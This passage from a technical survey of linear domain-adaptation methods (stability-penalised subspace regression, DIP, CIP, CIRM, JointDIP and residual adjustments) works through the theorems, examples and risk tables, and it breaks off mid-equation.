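For $b=0$, Dharmakeerthi and colleagues conclude that the restriction helps once the shift is large enough. With one hidden factor, this is true only if the factor varies less in the target than in the source. If it varies more in the target, $f_S$ lies between 0 and $f_T$, so source OLS is always at least as close to the oracle. For a factor that varies more in the target, the restriction can help only if $b$ and $\gamma$ have opposite signs, meaning that the factor's direct effect on the outcome opposes its effect through the features. With $f_S=1/2$ and $f_T=9/10$, $b$ must lie between $-1.3\gamma$ and $-0.5\gamma$. In the running example, the restriction beats source OLS when $\gamma<-1/4$, which includes accounts B and C but not A.

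### The penalised estimator

The estimator starts from an identity that holds for every slope (Proposition 4). With $D=\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S$,

$$R_T(\beta)=R_S(\beta)+(\beta-a)^\top D\,(\beta-a).$$

In the running example, the last term is $3(\beta_2-\tfrac13-\gamma)^2$. The analyst can't compute this term without knowing $a$, but can bound it if the variance of the hidden factor rises in every direction. For any $\xi>0$, the term is at most $(1+\xi)\,\beta^\top D\beta+(1+1/\xi)\,a^\top Da$. Only the first part of this bound depends on the slope, and the data determine that part.

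Dharmakeerthi and colleagues write the slope as $\beta=V\alpha$. The $p\times\ell$ matrix $V$ has perpendicular columns of length 1, which span a subspace, and $\alpha$ contains the coefficients within it. They minimise

$$R_S(V\alpha)+\rho\lVert\alpha\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert V^\top DV\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the last norm squares and adds up all the entries of the matrix. The three terms are the source error, a ridge penalty on the coefficients, and a penalty on the covariance difference inside the subspace. The last term does not involve $\alpha$, so it penalises the choice of subspace and not the size of the slope.

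The algorithm alternates between fitting the coefficients and turning the subspace:

1. For the current $V$, compute the ridge coefficients $\alpha=(V^\top\Sigma_SV+\rho I)^{-1}V^\top c_S$.
2. Compute the gradient $G=(I-VV^\top)\big[(\Sigma_SV\alpha-c_S)\alpha^\top+\eta\,DVV^\top DV\big]$.
3. Replace $V$ with $(V-tG)(I+t^2G^\top G)^{-1/2}$, choosing the step size $t$ by a line search, and repeat.

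The second factor in step 3 makes the columns perpendicular and of length 1 again, so the search stays on the Stiefel manifold, the set of all such matrices. (The paper prints a plus sign before $t$, which would increase the objective.) The problem is not convex, so different starting points can lead to different subspaces.

Raising $\eta$ turns the subspace away from directions whose variance has changed, and raising $\rho$ shrinks the coefficients. The dimension $\ell$ determines how far the subspace can avoid the shift. When $\ell=p$, $V$ spans all the features, so the subspace can't avoid the shift at all. The stability penalty is then constant, and the method reduces to ridge regression on the source.

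For the running example with $\ell=1$ and $\rho=0$, the slope moves from source OLS at $\eta=0$ towards covariance matching as $\eta$ grows. At $\eta=1$ it is about $(0.474,0.124)$. The target risks are:

| Account | $\eta=0$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta\to\infty$ | Oracle risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: features cause the outcome | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| B: outcome causes the features, second one noisier | 0.667 | 0.448 | 0.500 | 0.444 |
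| C: hidden variable disturbs second feature and outcome | 1.667 | 1.029 | 0.833 | 0.778 |

The best penalty weight is zero under account A, moderate under account B and as large as possible under account C. The objective is the same in all three cases, so the analyst can't use it to choose the weight.

### What the theory guarantees

Theorem 1 concerns the subspaces at which the algorithm can stop. Let $\varphi$ be the smallest angle between a direction in the learned subspace and a confounded direction, meaning one in the span of $\Delta$. For every stopping point with $\sin^2\varphi\ge\delta>0$,

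$$\cos^6\varphi\le\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_S)\,q_S^2}{4\,\delta\,\rho\,\eta^2\,m^4},$$

where $q_S=c_S^\top\Sigma_S^{-1}c_S$ is the variance of the source OLS predictions in the source and $m$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Lambda_T-\Lambda_S$. As $\eta$ grows, the learned subspace becomes perpendicular to every confounded direction. Progress is slow, since halving the bound on the cosine takes an eightfold increase in $\eta$. A weak shift in any component of the hidden factor makes $m$ small and the bound loose.

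The condition on $\varphi$ excludes subspaces that contain a confounded direction. If $\ell+r>p$, every subspace of dimension $\ell$ contains one, so the theorem applies to none of them. The analyst therefore needs $\ell\le p-r$, although $r$ is unknown.

Theorem 2 bounds the gap between the two risks. For any $\xi>0$,

$$R_T(V\alpha)-R_S(V\alpha)\le(1+\xi)\,a^\top Da+\frac{C_\xi}{\rho^{4/3}\eta^{2/3}},$$

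where $C_\xi$ does not depend on $\rho$ or $\eta$. The first term is, apart from the factor $1+\xi$, the gap of any predictor that avoids the confounded directions completely.

To conclude that the target risk is low, the analyst needs both a low source risk and a small gap, and the term $a^\top Da$ in the gap depends on the unknown $\gamma$. Predicting zero for everyone also has a gap of exactly $a^\top Da$, and a very large $\rho$ satisfies the bound by shrinking the predictor to zero. In the running example, the slope $(10,0)$ has the same gap as $(1/2,0)$, but its source risk is 181 instead of $1/2$. Under account C, the slope $(2/3,-1/3)$ has a gap of zero and a target risk of 1, while covariance matching has a larger gap of $1/3$ but a lower target risk of $5/6$.

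With finite samples, the algorithm replaces each covariance and cross-covariance with its estimate. Theorem 3 assumes $n$ cases from each domain, with the outcome and the length of the feature vector both bounded by $M$. If $\hat V$ minimises the estimated objective, then with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ its true objective value, halved as in the paper, exceeds the minimum by at most

$$9\Big(M+\frac{M^3}{\rho}\Big)^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\epsilon)}{n}}+C\,\eta\,\ell\left(\frac{\log(6p/\epsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(6p/\epsilon)}{n}}\right).$$

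The error falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. In large samples, if $\eta$ doubles, keeping the second term the same takes about four times as many cases, so strong stability penalties need a lot of data. The theorem covers the global minimiser, which the algorithm may not find, and it bounds the objective, not the target risk.

### Results on real data

The main application uses Tabellini's data on the economic development of European regions. The outcome is economic output in the 1990s, and the five features are institutions, literacy, school enrolment, culture and urbanisation. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues fit the model to regions that were less than 2% urban in the 1850s and predict output in regions that were more than 10% urban. They choose $\ell$ and the penalty weights using outcomes for about 20% of the target regions, which makes the problem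 easier than if they had no target outcomes.

The best dimension is $\ell=3$, and stronger stability penalties improve the target predictions. Fitting a one-dimensional subspace with $\rho=0$ and raising $\eta$ from $10^{-12}$ to 100 shows which features the penalty favours. The weight moves towards institutions, the feature that Tabellini had argued is a valid instrument, even though the algorithm had no information about that argument.

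The other three applications use no target outcomes for tuning.

| Outcome | Source | Target | $p$ | $\ell$ | $\rho$ | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned by forest fires in Portugal | other months | June to August | 7 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. | spring | autumn | 6 | 5 | 3 | 500 |
| Wine quality | white wine | red wine | 11 | 7 | 7 | 1000 |

With these settings, the target risk is lower than source OLS's on all three datasets. Every combination of weights tested beats source OLS for wine, but some do worse for fires and bicycles. As $\eta$ grows, the source risk rises and the gap mostly falls, so the target risk often falls at first and then rises, as it does under account B. The bicycle model has six features and a five-dimensional subspace, so Theorem 1 could apply there only if the hidden factor has a single component.

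The settings come from rules of thumb. The dimension $\ell$ is the smallest number of principal components that explains 90% of the variance of the pooled features. The ridge weight, with standardised features, is about a tenth of the source OLS risk divided by the squared length of the OLS slope. The stability weight is chosen to make the third term of the objective comparable in size to the others.

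The rule for $\ell$ is the weakest of these because it depends on how much the features vary, not on how much their variance has changed. In the running example with equal samples, the first principal component explains 73% of the pooled variance, so the rule selects both components. The stability penalty then has no effect, whatever its weight.

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues also suggest testing whether the feature distribution has shifted. The analyst computes the largest change in second moment along any direction, then repeatedly shuffles the cases between the domains and recomputes it. If the original value is larger than most of the shuffled ones, the shift is unlikely to be due to chance. The test does not show whether the cause of the shift also affects the outcome.

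### Using the unstable directions

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Shift Happens* that when hidden confounding shifts, the most informative predictions require relationships specific to each environment as well as stable ones. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope because the mean of the hidden confounder differs between environments. Adding each environment's feature mean, standard deviation and quantiles to the regression recovers the positive slope. Adding a proxy for the confounder improves predictions further.

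That remedy needs outcomes from several environments. With a single source, the environment summaries are the same for every labelled case, so the regression can't estimate their coefficients.

A second labelled source would also help in the model of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues, who leave that extension to future work. As with the causal slope in *Causal Dantzig*, the analyst can estimate $a$ from the two sources using $c_2-c_1=(\Sigma_2-\Sigma_1)\,a$. The formula for $c_T$ requires $a$ only along the confounded directions, so it is enough that every component of the hidden factor contributes to the difference. Suppose that in the running example $E$ has variance 1 in a second source. Under account C, the covariance between $X_2$ and $Y$ is 1 in the first source and $2/3$ in the second, so it falls by $1/3$ for each unit of extra variance in $X_2$. The variance of $X_2$ is 3 higher in the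 target than in the first source, so the target covariance must be 0. The analyst can then compute the oracle slope, including its negative weight on $X_2$, without any target outcomes.

*Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) also looks for a stable subspace, using data from many points in time. It seeks one rotation of the features that makes the covariance matrix block diagonal at every time point, so that rotated features in different blocks are always uncorrelated. It then uses these blocks to separate an invariant subspace from a residual one. The decomposition is unique only if the covariance matrices vary enough over time.

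## When the outcome itself is intervened on

A disease may be more common in the target than in the source, or a hospital's patients may be sicker on average. Resetting the intercept and matching the mean don't account for such a change, because both keep the average prediction at its source value. The change is hard to correct for, since it may not be possible to estimate its size from the target features.

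Chen and Bühlmann show this with a single feature. In the target,

$$Y=m_T+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X=2Y+a_T+\varepsilon_X,$$

where the noises have variances 1 and 0.1. The analyst sees that $X$ has mean 3 and variance 4.1. (The paper prints 1.1, but its equations imply $4+0.1$.) The mean of $X$ is $2m_T+a_T$, so the shifts $(a_T,m_T)$ could be $(0,1.5)$, $(1,1)$ or $(3,0)$. All three give $X$ exactly the same distribution. The best predictor is $m_T+0.49\,(X-3)$, so its slope is the same in each case, but the average prediction should be 1.5, 1 or 0. The oracle risk is only 0.024. An analyst who assumes an outcome mean of 0 when it is 1.5 adds 2.25 to that.

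### What an outcome shift does to mean matching

In Chen and Bühlmann's third example, the outcome has variance 0.2 and affects the two features, the first with coefficient 1 and the second with coefficient −1. Both feature noises have variance 0.1, and all three noise means fall from 1 in the source to −1 in the target.

The first feature's mean falls from 2 to −2. The second's stays at 0 because the fall in the outcome raises it by as much as the fall in its own noise lowers it. DIP with mean matching therefore drops the first feature and keeps the second. Its average prediction stays at 1 while the outcome mean falls to −1, and this difference accounts for 4 of its target risk of 4.066. Source OLS has a risk of only 0.200 because its average prediction falls to −0.6, most of the way to the new outcome mean. The oracle's risk is 0.040.

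Corollary 4 of the paper gives the general result. Write $m_S$ and $m_T$ for the outcome means, and as before let $\sigma^2$ be the outcome variance around them and $d=a_S-a_T$ the shift in the feature noise. Then

$$R_T(\text{DIP})=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\kappa\sin^2\theta}+(m_S-m_T)^2 ,$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle between $b$ and $d+(m_S-m_T)\,b$. The outcome shift does damage twice. It adds its full square to the risk, and it also turns the excluded direction towards $b$, so the constraint removes more of what the features reveal about the outcome.

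### Conditionally invariant components

If some features still depend on the outcome in the same way after an intervention, they show how the outcome has shifted. Chen and Bühlmann take this idea from Gong and colleagues (2016) and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2021) and build on it. A conditionally invariant component is a combination of features whose distribution given the outcome is the same in every domain. A constant meets this definition trivially, so the component must also help predict the outcome.

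Suppose there are $K$ labelled sources. In source $k$ the features are $X=H(bY+a_k+\varepsilon_X)$, with $H=(I-B)^{-1}$. For a given outcome $y$, the combination $\beta^\top X$ has mean $\beta^\top Hb\,y+\beta^\top Ha_k$, and only the second term depends on the domain. Chen and Bühlmann make two assumptions about it:

- The differences $a_k-a_1$ between the sources span fewer than $p$ dimensions, so at least one combination of features is invariant across the sources.
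- The difference $a_T-a_1$ lies in the same span, so every combination that is invariant across the sources is also invariant in the target.

The outcome means can differ in any way. The first assumption holds whenever there are no more sources than features, because $K$ sources give only $K-1$ differences. The second becomes more plausible with every source added. The analyst can partly test it by checking whether the change in the feature means between source 1 and the target is a combination of the vectors $H(a_k-a_1)$ and $Hb$, which can be estimated from the sources. If it is not, the assumption is false.

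Finding these components requires at least two labelled sources. The analyst has to compare two domains with observed outcomes to see whether a feature's relation to the outcome has changed, and the target has no observed outcomes. The running example has only one source, so this approach does not work there.

In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) study how many sources are enough for classification, where the outcome is one of several classes. They assume Gaussian features whose class means shift within a subspace. Let $\Pi$ be the average squared difference in a component's class means between sources, relative to its variance, and let $\zeta$ measure how large the target shift is compared with typical source shifts. Proposition 9 implies that the probability of any prediction, given the true class, differs between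 a source and the target by at most $\sqrt{2\zeta\Pi}$, with $\zeta$ and $\Pi$ taken for the class where their product is largest.

This makes the span assumption quantitative. A small dependence on the domain that the analyst fails to remove does more harm if the target has shifted much further than the sources. For random Gaussian shifts, Wu and colleagues show that $\zeta$ stays bounded with high probability once the number of sources is proportional to the dimension of the shifts. A problem with 50 independent kinds of shift would need on the order of 50 labelled sources, which few applications have.

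### The conditional invariance penalty

The conditional invariance penalty (CIP) regresses the outcome on conditionally invariant components only. For linear predictors it has three steps:

1. In each source, regress every feature on the outcome. With unlimited data, the intercepts are the entries of $Ha_k$ and the coefficients are the entries of $Hb$.
2. Subtract the first source's intercepts from those of every other source. The differences span the directions to exclude. With finite samples, put them side by side in a matrix and keep its leading singular vectors.
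3. Pool the sources and regress the outcome on the combinations of features perpendicular to those directions.

For example, suppose three instruments measure the outcome as $X_j=Y+\text{offset}_j+\varepsilon_j$, where the outcome and all noises have variance 1. All three sources have an outcome mean of 0. The first has no offsets, the second has an offset of 1 on the second instrument, and the third has an offset of 1 on the third instrument. In the target, the outcome mean is 2 and the second instrument has an offset of −4, so the feature means are $(2,-2,2)$.

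Step 2 shows that the intercepts of $X_2$ and $X_3$ vary between sources. CIP excludes both and regresses $Y$ on $X_1$, which gives the slopes $(1/2,0,0)$. It uses no target data and discards the third instrument, which works the same way in the target as in the first source.

### Conditional invariant residual matching

Chen and Bühlmann propose conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM). It uses the CIP prediction in place of the missing target outcomes, removes the outcome's contribution from the features, and then matches means as DIP does. Let $\beta_C$ be the CIP slope.

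1. Compute the proxy $\beta_C^\top X$ in source $k$ and in the target.
2. Divide each feature's covariance with the outcome by the proxy's covariance with the outcome, and collect the ratios in a vector $\vartheta$.
3. Form the residual features $\tilde X=X-\vartheta\,(\beta_C^\top X)$.
4. Regress the outcome on the original features in source $k$, subject to the constraint that $\beta^\top\tilde X$ has the same mean in source $k$ and in the target.

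(Step 2 should use deviations from each source's own means. The paper's formula pools the sources, which can bring part of the outcome shift back in if feature and outcome shifts are correlated across sources.)

The subtraction works because $\vartheta=Hb/(\beta_C^\top Hb)$. The proxy contains $\beta_C^\top Hb\,Y$, and multiplying the proxy by $\vartheta$ turns this term into $Hb\,Y$, the outcome's contribution to $X$. The remainder after subtraction differs between the domains only through the feature noise. The constraint becomes $\beta^\top H(a_k-a_T)=0$, the same constraint DIP would impose if the outcome had not shifted.

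With three instruments, the proxy is $X_1/2$ and $\vartheta=(2,2,2)$, so the residual features are $(0,\;X_2-X_1,\;X_3-X_1)$. Their means are all 0 in the first source and $(0,-4,0)$ in the target. CIRM therefore excludes the second instrument and regresses $Y$ on the other two, which gives slopes $(1/3,0,1/3)$.

Theorem 5 gives the target risks:

$$R_T(\text{CIP})=\frac{\sigma^2+\Delta}{1+\kappa_C}+\frac{(m_T-\bar m)^2-\Delta}{(1+\kappa_C)^2},\qquad
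R_T(\text{CIRM}_k)=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\kappa_k}+\frac{(m_T-m_k)^2}{(1+\kappa_k)^2}.$$

Here $\bar m$ and $\Delta$ are the mean and variance of the outcome means across the sources. The quantities $\kappa_C$ and $\kappa_k$ are the counterparts of $\kappa$ for the combinations each method retains, and $\kappa_C$ uses the pooled outcome variance $\sigma^2+\Delta$. The example has $\Delta=0$, $\kappa_C=1$ and $\kappa_k=2$.

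| Predictor | Slopes | Average target prediction | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source OLS | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 1/2 | 2.500 |
| Source OLS, intercept reset to the source outcome mean | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 0 | 4.250 |
| DIP | (2/11, 4/11, 2/11) | 0 | 4.273 |
| CIP | (1/2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.500 |
| CIRM | (1/3, 0, 1/3) | 4/3 | 0.778 |
| Oracle | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 2 | 0.250 |

DIP gives the most weight to the second instrument, the only one whose offset differs between the first source and the target. That instrument's low readings are needed to cancel the real rise in the other two.

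CIRM's advantage over CIP grows with the number of sources, because CIP excludes every direction in which any two sources differ, up to $K-1$ directions, while CIRM excludes only one. With 100 features, 21 sources, $\kappa=4$, shifts in random directions and no outcome shift, CIP's risk would typically be about $\sigma^2/4.2$. CIRM's would match DIP's, at about $\sigma^2/4.96$.

### The part of the outcome shift that remains

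CIRM divides the squared outcome shift by $(1+\kappa_k)^2$ but does not remove it. A remainder is left because the features are noisy, so least squares shrinks every prediction towards the mean of the source outcomes. In the example, when the outcome mean moves by 2, the average CIRM prediction moves by only $4/3$. Less noisy features reduce both the shrinkage and the remainder.

Chen and Bühlmann argue that some dependence on the outcome shift is unavoidable under their two assumptions, because these allow $b$ to lie in the span of the differences $a_k-a_1$. If it does, raising the outcome mean by 1 and changing the feature noise by $-b$ satisfies both assumptions and leaves every feature unchanged, as in the one-feature example. In this case, CIP fails because the combinations it retains contain no information about the outcome, and CIRM is undefined because the denominator of $\vartheta$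 is zero.

If $b$ lies outside the span, the data do determine the new outcome mean:

$$m_T=m_k+\frac{\beta_C^\top(\mu_T-\mu_k)}{\beta_C^\top Hb}.$$

In the example, the mean of $X_1$ rises by 2, and $X_1$ rises by 1 for each unit of the outcome, so the outcome mean must have risen by 2. A mean shift leaves the best slopes unchanged, so the analyst can keep the source OLS slopes, set the average prediction to 2, and reach the oracle risk of 0.250. CIRM misses this risk only because it keeps an intercept fitted to the source outcomes. The correction is less reliable when the components vary only weakly with the outcome, because dividing by a small number magnifies sampling error.

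Wu and colleagues use the classification version of this correction. Suppose a classifier built on conditionally invariant components predicts class 1 for 80% of class 1 cases and 20% of class 0 cases. If it predicts class 1 for 26% of the target cases, class 1 must make up 10% of the target, because $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9=0.26$. They reweight the source cases to match these class frequencies and refit.

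In one simulation, the share of class 1 falls from 50% in the source to 10% in the target, and the reweighting raises CIP's target accuracy from 75.7% to 90.4%. The reweighted classifier has learned little beyond the new class frequencies, since always choosing class 0 would score 90% on the target, and the classifier is right on only 50.3% of the balanced source cases.

### When the outcome's effect on the features changes

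An intervention can also change how strongly the outcome affects each feature, which Ha and Chen call an anticausal weight shift. The vector $b$ becomes $b_k$ in source $k$ and $b_T$ in the target, while $B$ and the noise distributions stay the same. They assume that $b_T-b_1$ lies in the span of the differences $b_k-b_1$ and that $b_1$ does not. The second condition ensures that the invariant components still carry information about the outcome.

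Ha and Chen illustrate in an appendix why matching the distribution of the predictions fails here. Two features have independent noise of variance 1, as does the outcome, and the outcome's effect on the second feature changes sign. Let the weights be $(1,2)$ in the first source and $(1,-2)$ in the target. Then

$$\Sigma_S=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_T=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

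The prediction variances differ by $8\beta_1\beta_2$, so covariance matching has to drop one feature, and it can be either one. It keeps $X_2$, which predicts better in the source, and every prediction in the target is then in the wrong direction.

CIP avoids this if there is a second source in which the outcome has no effect on $X_2$. Regressing the features on the outcome then gives the coefficients $(1,2)$ in the first source and $(1,0)$ in the second. Only the second entry differs, so CIP excludes $X_2$. The steps are the same as for a mean shift, except that the analyst compares coefficients instead of intercepts.

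| Predictor | Slopes | Risk in the first source | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source OLS | (1/6, 1/3) | 0.167 | 2.389 |
| Covariance matching | (0, 2/5) | 0.200 | 3.400 |
| CIP | (1/2, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Oracle | (1/6, −1/3) | 2.389 | 0.167 |

Predicting the mean would give a risk of 1. The plug-in estimator does even worse than covariance matching, with a target risk of 5.5. The analyst could have ruled out both estimators in advance. The covariance difference has eigenvalues 4 and −4, which a confounded additive shift cannot produce. The plug-in predictions have variance 3.5, which is more than the variance of the outcome.

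Ha and Chen show that the CIP slope is the best one in the target among those that avoid the excluded directions. The price of the constraint therefore has the same form as for covariance matching. In the example it is $1/3$, because the oracle makes good use of $X_2$ with a negative weight that CIP has no way to learn. (A few labelled target cases would supply it.)

In their simulations with 100 features, whether CIP has lower excess risk than covariance matching depends on the kind of shift. When $b$ varies in four directions, the average excess risk is 17.3 for source OLS, 22.7 for covariance matching and 0.84 for CIP. When a hidden factor with five components shifts the features and the outcome instead, CIP's excess risk is 147, about six times that of covariance matching.

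### Detecting and avoiding sign flips

Wu and colleagues call a feature such as $X_2$ label-flipping, meaning that its correlation with a class has opposite signs in the source and the target. They prove that DIP can match the feature distributions perfectly and still swap the classes. The analyst could not detect the swap from the source risk or the matching condition.

A conditionally invariant component can provide the warning. Let $h$ be any classifier and $h_{\text{inv}}$ a conditionally invariant one, and let $D_S$ and $D_T$ be the shares of source and target cases on which the two disagree. If the class frequencies have not changed, Theorem 12 of the paper implies that the error rates satisfy

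$$R_T(h)\ \ge\ R_S(h)+(D_T-D_S)-2R_S(h_{\text{inv}}).$$

The right side can be computed without target outcomes. If $h$ is wrong on 1% of source cases and $h_{\text{inv}}$ on 5%, and they disagree on 5% of source cases and 60% of target cases, then $h$ is wrong on at least 46% of target cases.

The triangle inequality gives a similar bound for regression:

$$\sqrt{R_T(h)}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_T\big[(h-h_{\text{inv}})^2\big]}-\sqrt{R_T(h_{\text{inv}})} .$$

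If the outcome distribution has not changed, the risk of $h_{\text{inv}}$ is the same in both domains, so the analyst also knows the last term. In the two-feature example, the predictions of covariance matching and CIP differ by 2.1 in mean square on the target, so the target risk of covariance matching must be at least 0.55. This bound is far below the true risk of 3.4 but above CIP's 0.5, so the analyst can reject covariance matching without any target outcomes.

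The same components can also stop DIP from choosing a flipped feature. Wu and colleagues' JointDIP matches the joint distribution of the learned features and the known invariant components across domains, rather than the distribution of the learned features alone. In the two-feature example, $X_2$ rises with $X_1$ in the source and falls with it in the target, so no predictor that uses $X_2$ can match the joint distribution. They prove that JointDIP keeps only conditionally invariant features when the learned features are linear, the classes are equally common, and the known components have a different mean in every class. If the learned features also have enough dimensions, JointDIP's target risk is no higher than that of the best classifier built on the known components alone.

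A simulation tests this with 11 sources and 18 features. Six features have shifting means, six reverse their relation to the class between the last source and the target, and six are stable. DIP and JointDIP learn from the last source, and JointDIP also uses the components that CIP finds in all 11 sources. DIP is right on 93.5% of source cases but only 34.5% of target cases, which is worse than guessing. CIP is right on 81.8% of target cases. JointDIP does better, at 85.4%, because it also uses the features with shifting means.

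The damage is sometimes smaller. In a test on handwritten digits, a white bar in the corner mostly marks high digits in the source and low digits in the target. DIP is still more accurate than a network trained only on the source (91.0% against 87.8%), and JointDIP reaches 93.5%. CIP relies on invariant components, so it does poorly when there are none. In another simulation, where the means of all ten features shift, its accuracy is 55.9%, while DIP's is 87.6%.

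How tight the warning bound is depends on the accuracy of CIP, the invariant classifier it relies on. On the digits, where CIP is more than 90% accurate in the source domains, the bound closely tracks DIP's true accuracy. In the 18-feature simulation, CIP is wrong on about 18% of source cases, and subtracting twice that error rate makes the bound too loose to be useful. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the bound only to the cases on which CIP is most confident. For some settings of DIP's penalty, the bound then shows that DIP is wrong on more than half of these cases.

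## When some features are causes of the outcome and others are effects

The guarantees for DIP, CIP and CIRM require every feature to be an effect of the outcome. Many datasets also include causes, as in the skin cancer example, and a matching method then removes shifts that should change the prediction.

### A cause among the effects

The fourth example in Chen and Bühlmann has three features and many labelled sources. In every domain,

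$$X_1=a_1+\varepsilon_1,\quad Y=X_1+a_Y,\quad X_2=Y+a_2+\varepsilon_2,\quad X_3=Y+\varepsilon_3 .$$

The feature noises have variance 0.1, and the outcome has no noise of its own. The shifts $a_1$, $a_Y$ and $a_2$ all equal 1 in the first source and 0 in the target. In the other sources they are random, with variance 10.

| Predictor | Prediction | Target risk |
|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficients (also the oracle) | $X_1$ | 0 |
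| OLS on the pooled sources | about $X_3$ | 0.1 |
| CIP | about $X_3$ | 0.1 |
| CIRM with the first source | $X_1+1$ | 1 |
| DIP with the first source | $2+\tfrac43X_1-\tfrac13X_2-\tfrac16X_3$ | 4.0 |

The outcome mean falls from 2 in the first source to 0 in the target. Half of the fall comes from $X_1$ and half from the outcome's own shift. DIP keeps the average prediction at 2, which adds 4 to its risk. Without the outcome's own shift, DIP's average prediction would still be too high by 1, because its constraint cancels the effect of the fall in $X_1$ on that average.

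CIRM fails in a different way. It subtracts the outcome's contribution from every feature, but $X_1$ contains no such contribution, so the correction makes no sense for it. Chen and Bühlmann blame the failure on matching $X_1$, yet the solution they report has the right slopes. Its entire error comes from keeping the first source's intercept, which includes that source's outcome shift of 1. (If CIRM's ratios use deviations from each source's own means, matching does distort the slopes. They become $(1/3,1/3,1/6)$, although the risk is only 0.128.)

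The causal coefficients predict perfectly here only because the target has no outcome shift. If $a_Y$ were 1 in the target, their risk would be 1, while CIP's would still be about 0.1.

### Removing the causes first

Chen and Bühlmann's repair removes the influence of the causes from everything else, adapts what is left, and then puts the causes back. The analyst first sorts the features into two groups. $X_D$ contains the descendants of the outcome, meaning its direct and indirect effects. $X_P$ contains the upstream features, which are direct causes of the outcome or of a feature in $X_D$. The procedure is then:

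1. In the source, regress $Y$ on $X_P$ to get slopes $\gamma$, and regress each feature in $X_D$ on $X_P$ to get a matrix of slopes $\Gamma$.
2. Form the residuals $Y'=Y-\gamma^\top X_P$ and $X'=X_D-\Gamma^\top X_P$. Leave the regression intercepts in, so that mean shifts remain visible.
3. Apply DIP, CIP or CIRM to the residuals, which gives a slope $\beta$ and an intercept $\beta_0$.
4. Predict $\gamma^\top X_P+\beta^\top(X_D-\Gamma^\top X_P)+\beta_0$.

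This works because the residuals follow an anticausal model:

$$Y'=a_Y+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X'=B_DX'+b_DY'+a_D+\varepsilon_D .$$

The upstream features, and any shift in them, no longer appear at this stage. The last step adds the features back through $\gamma^\top X_P$, which changes the prediction by the right amount.

The analyst needs to know the two groups but not the full causal graph. The method also assumes that the coefficients are the same in every domain and that no hidden confounder links $X_P$ to the outcome or its effects. (For CIP and CIRM, Chen and Bühlmann run the first step on the pooled sources. This can bias $\gamma$ if shifts in the causes are correlated with shifts in the outcome across sources, so centring each source first is safer.)

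Corollary 7 of the paper gives the target risk of DIP on residuals when there is one source and no intervention on the outcome. In the notation used for ordinary DIP,

$$R_T=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\kappa_D\sin^2\theta_D},\qquad R_T(\text{oracle})=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\kappa_D}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome noise, and $\kappa_D$ and $\theta_D$ are computed from the effects alone. The causal coefficients have risk $\sigma^2$, so DIP on residuals never has higher risk.

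For example, let $X_1$ cause $Y$, and let $Y$ cause $X_2$ and $X_3$, all with coefficient 1. Every noise term has variance 1, and all source means are 0. In the target, the mean of $X_1$ rises by 2, and a separate shift adds 3 to $X_2$. The outcome mean therefore rises to 2, and the feature means become $(2,5,2)$.

| Predictor | Slopes | Average target prediction | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
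| Causal coefficients | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.000 |
| Source OLS | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 3 | 1.333 |
| DIP, all features treated as effects | (1/30, −4/15, 19/30) | 0 | 5.233 |
| DIP on residuals, correct groups | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 2 | 0.500 |
| DIP on residuals, $X_2$ placed upstream | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 7/2 | 2.750 |
| Oracle | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2 | 0.333 |

Both kinds of grouping error can make predictions worse. Treating the cause as an effect brings back ordinary DIP, which removes the real rise in the outcome from the prediction. Treating $X_2$ as a cause makes the prediction depend on its misleading value. Treating $X_3$ as a cause, however, wouldn't change the predictor here, because the equation for $X_3$ hasn't changed.

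An analyst who knows which features are causes and which are effects can do better still after a pure mean shift. The outcome mean must have risen by 2, which is $\gamma^\top$ times the change in the mean of $X_P$. The analyst can therefore obtain the oracle predictor by keeping the source OLS slopes and adjusting the intercept so that the average prediction is 2.

The residual methods need a similar correction in Chen and Bühlmann's fourth example. Within the first source, $Y-X_1$ is constant, so DIP and CIRM on residuals both return $X_1+1$, with a risk of 1. But across the sources, $X_3-X_1$ rises by 1 for each unit of $Y-X_1$. The mean of $X_3-X_1$ falls from 1 in the first source to 0 in the target, so the outcome's own shift must have fallen to 0. Correcting the intercept gives the oracle prediction, $X_1$.

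The plug-in estimator also works on residuals. Suppose $X_1$ has variance 2, $Y=X_1/2+\varepsilon_Y$ and $X_2=Y+\varepsilon_2$, with noise variances $1/2$ and 1. This chain reproduces the source data of the running example. Let the variances of $X_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ both rise to 4. The ordinary plug-in slope is then $(7/36,1/9)$, with risk 0.694, because the estimator treats the extra variance of the cause as noise. Applied to residuals, the estimator gives the oracle slope, $(4/9,1/9)$, with risk 0.444.

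### When the outcome's coefficients change

The residual methods take $\gamma$ from the source, so they fail if the causes affect the outcome differently in the target. *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) shows that features that the outcome affects can be used to find the new coefficients.

Let $\hat Y_S$ be the best linear prediction of $Y$ from a set of features $S$. Let $\hat X_k$ be the best linear prediction of one feature, $X_k$, from a set $R$ of other features. The coefficients of both predictions may vary between domains. The invariant matching property holds if

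$$\hat Y_S=\lambda\,\hat X_k+\eta^\top X$$

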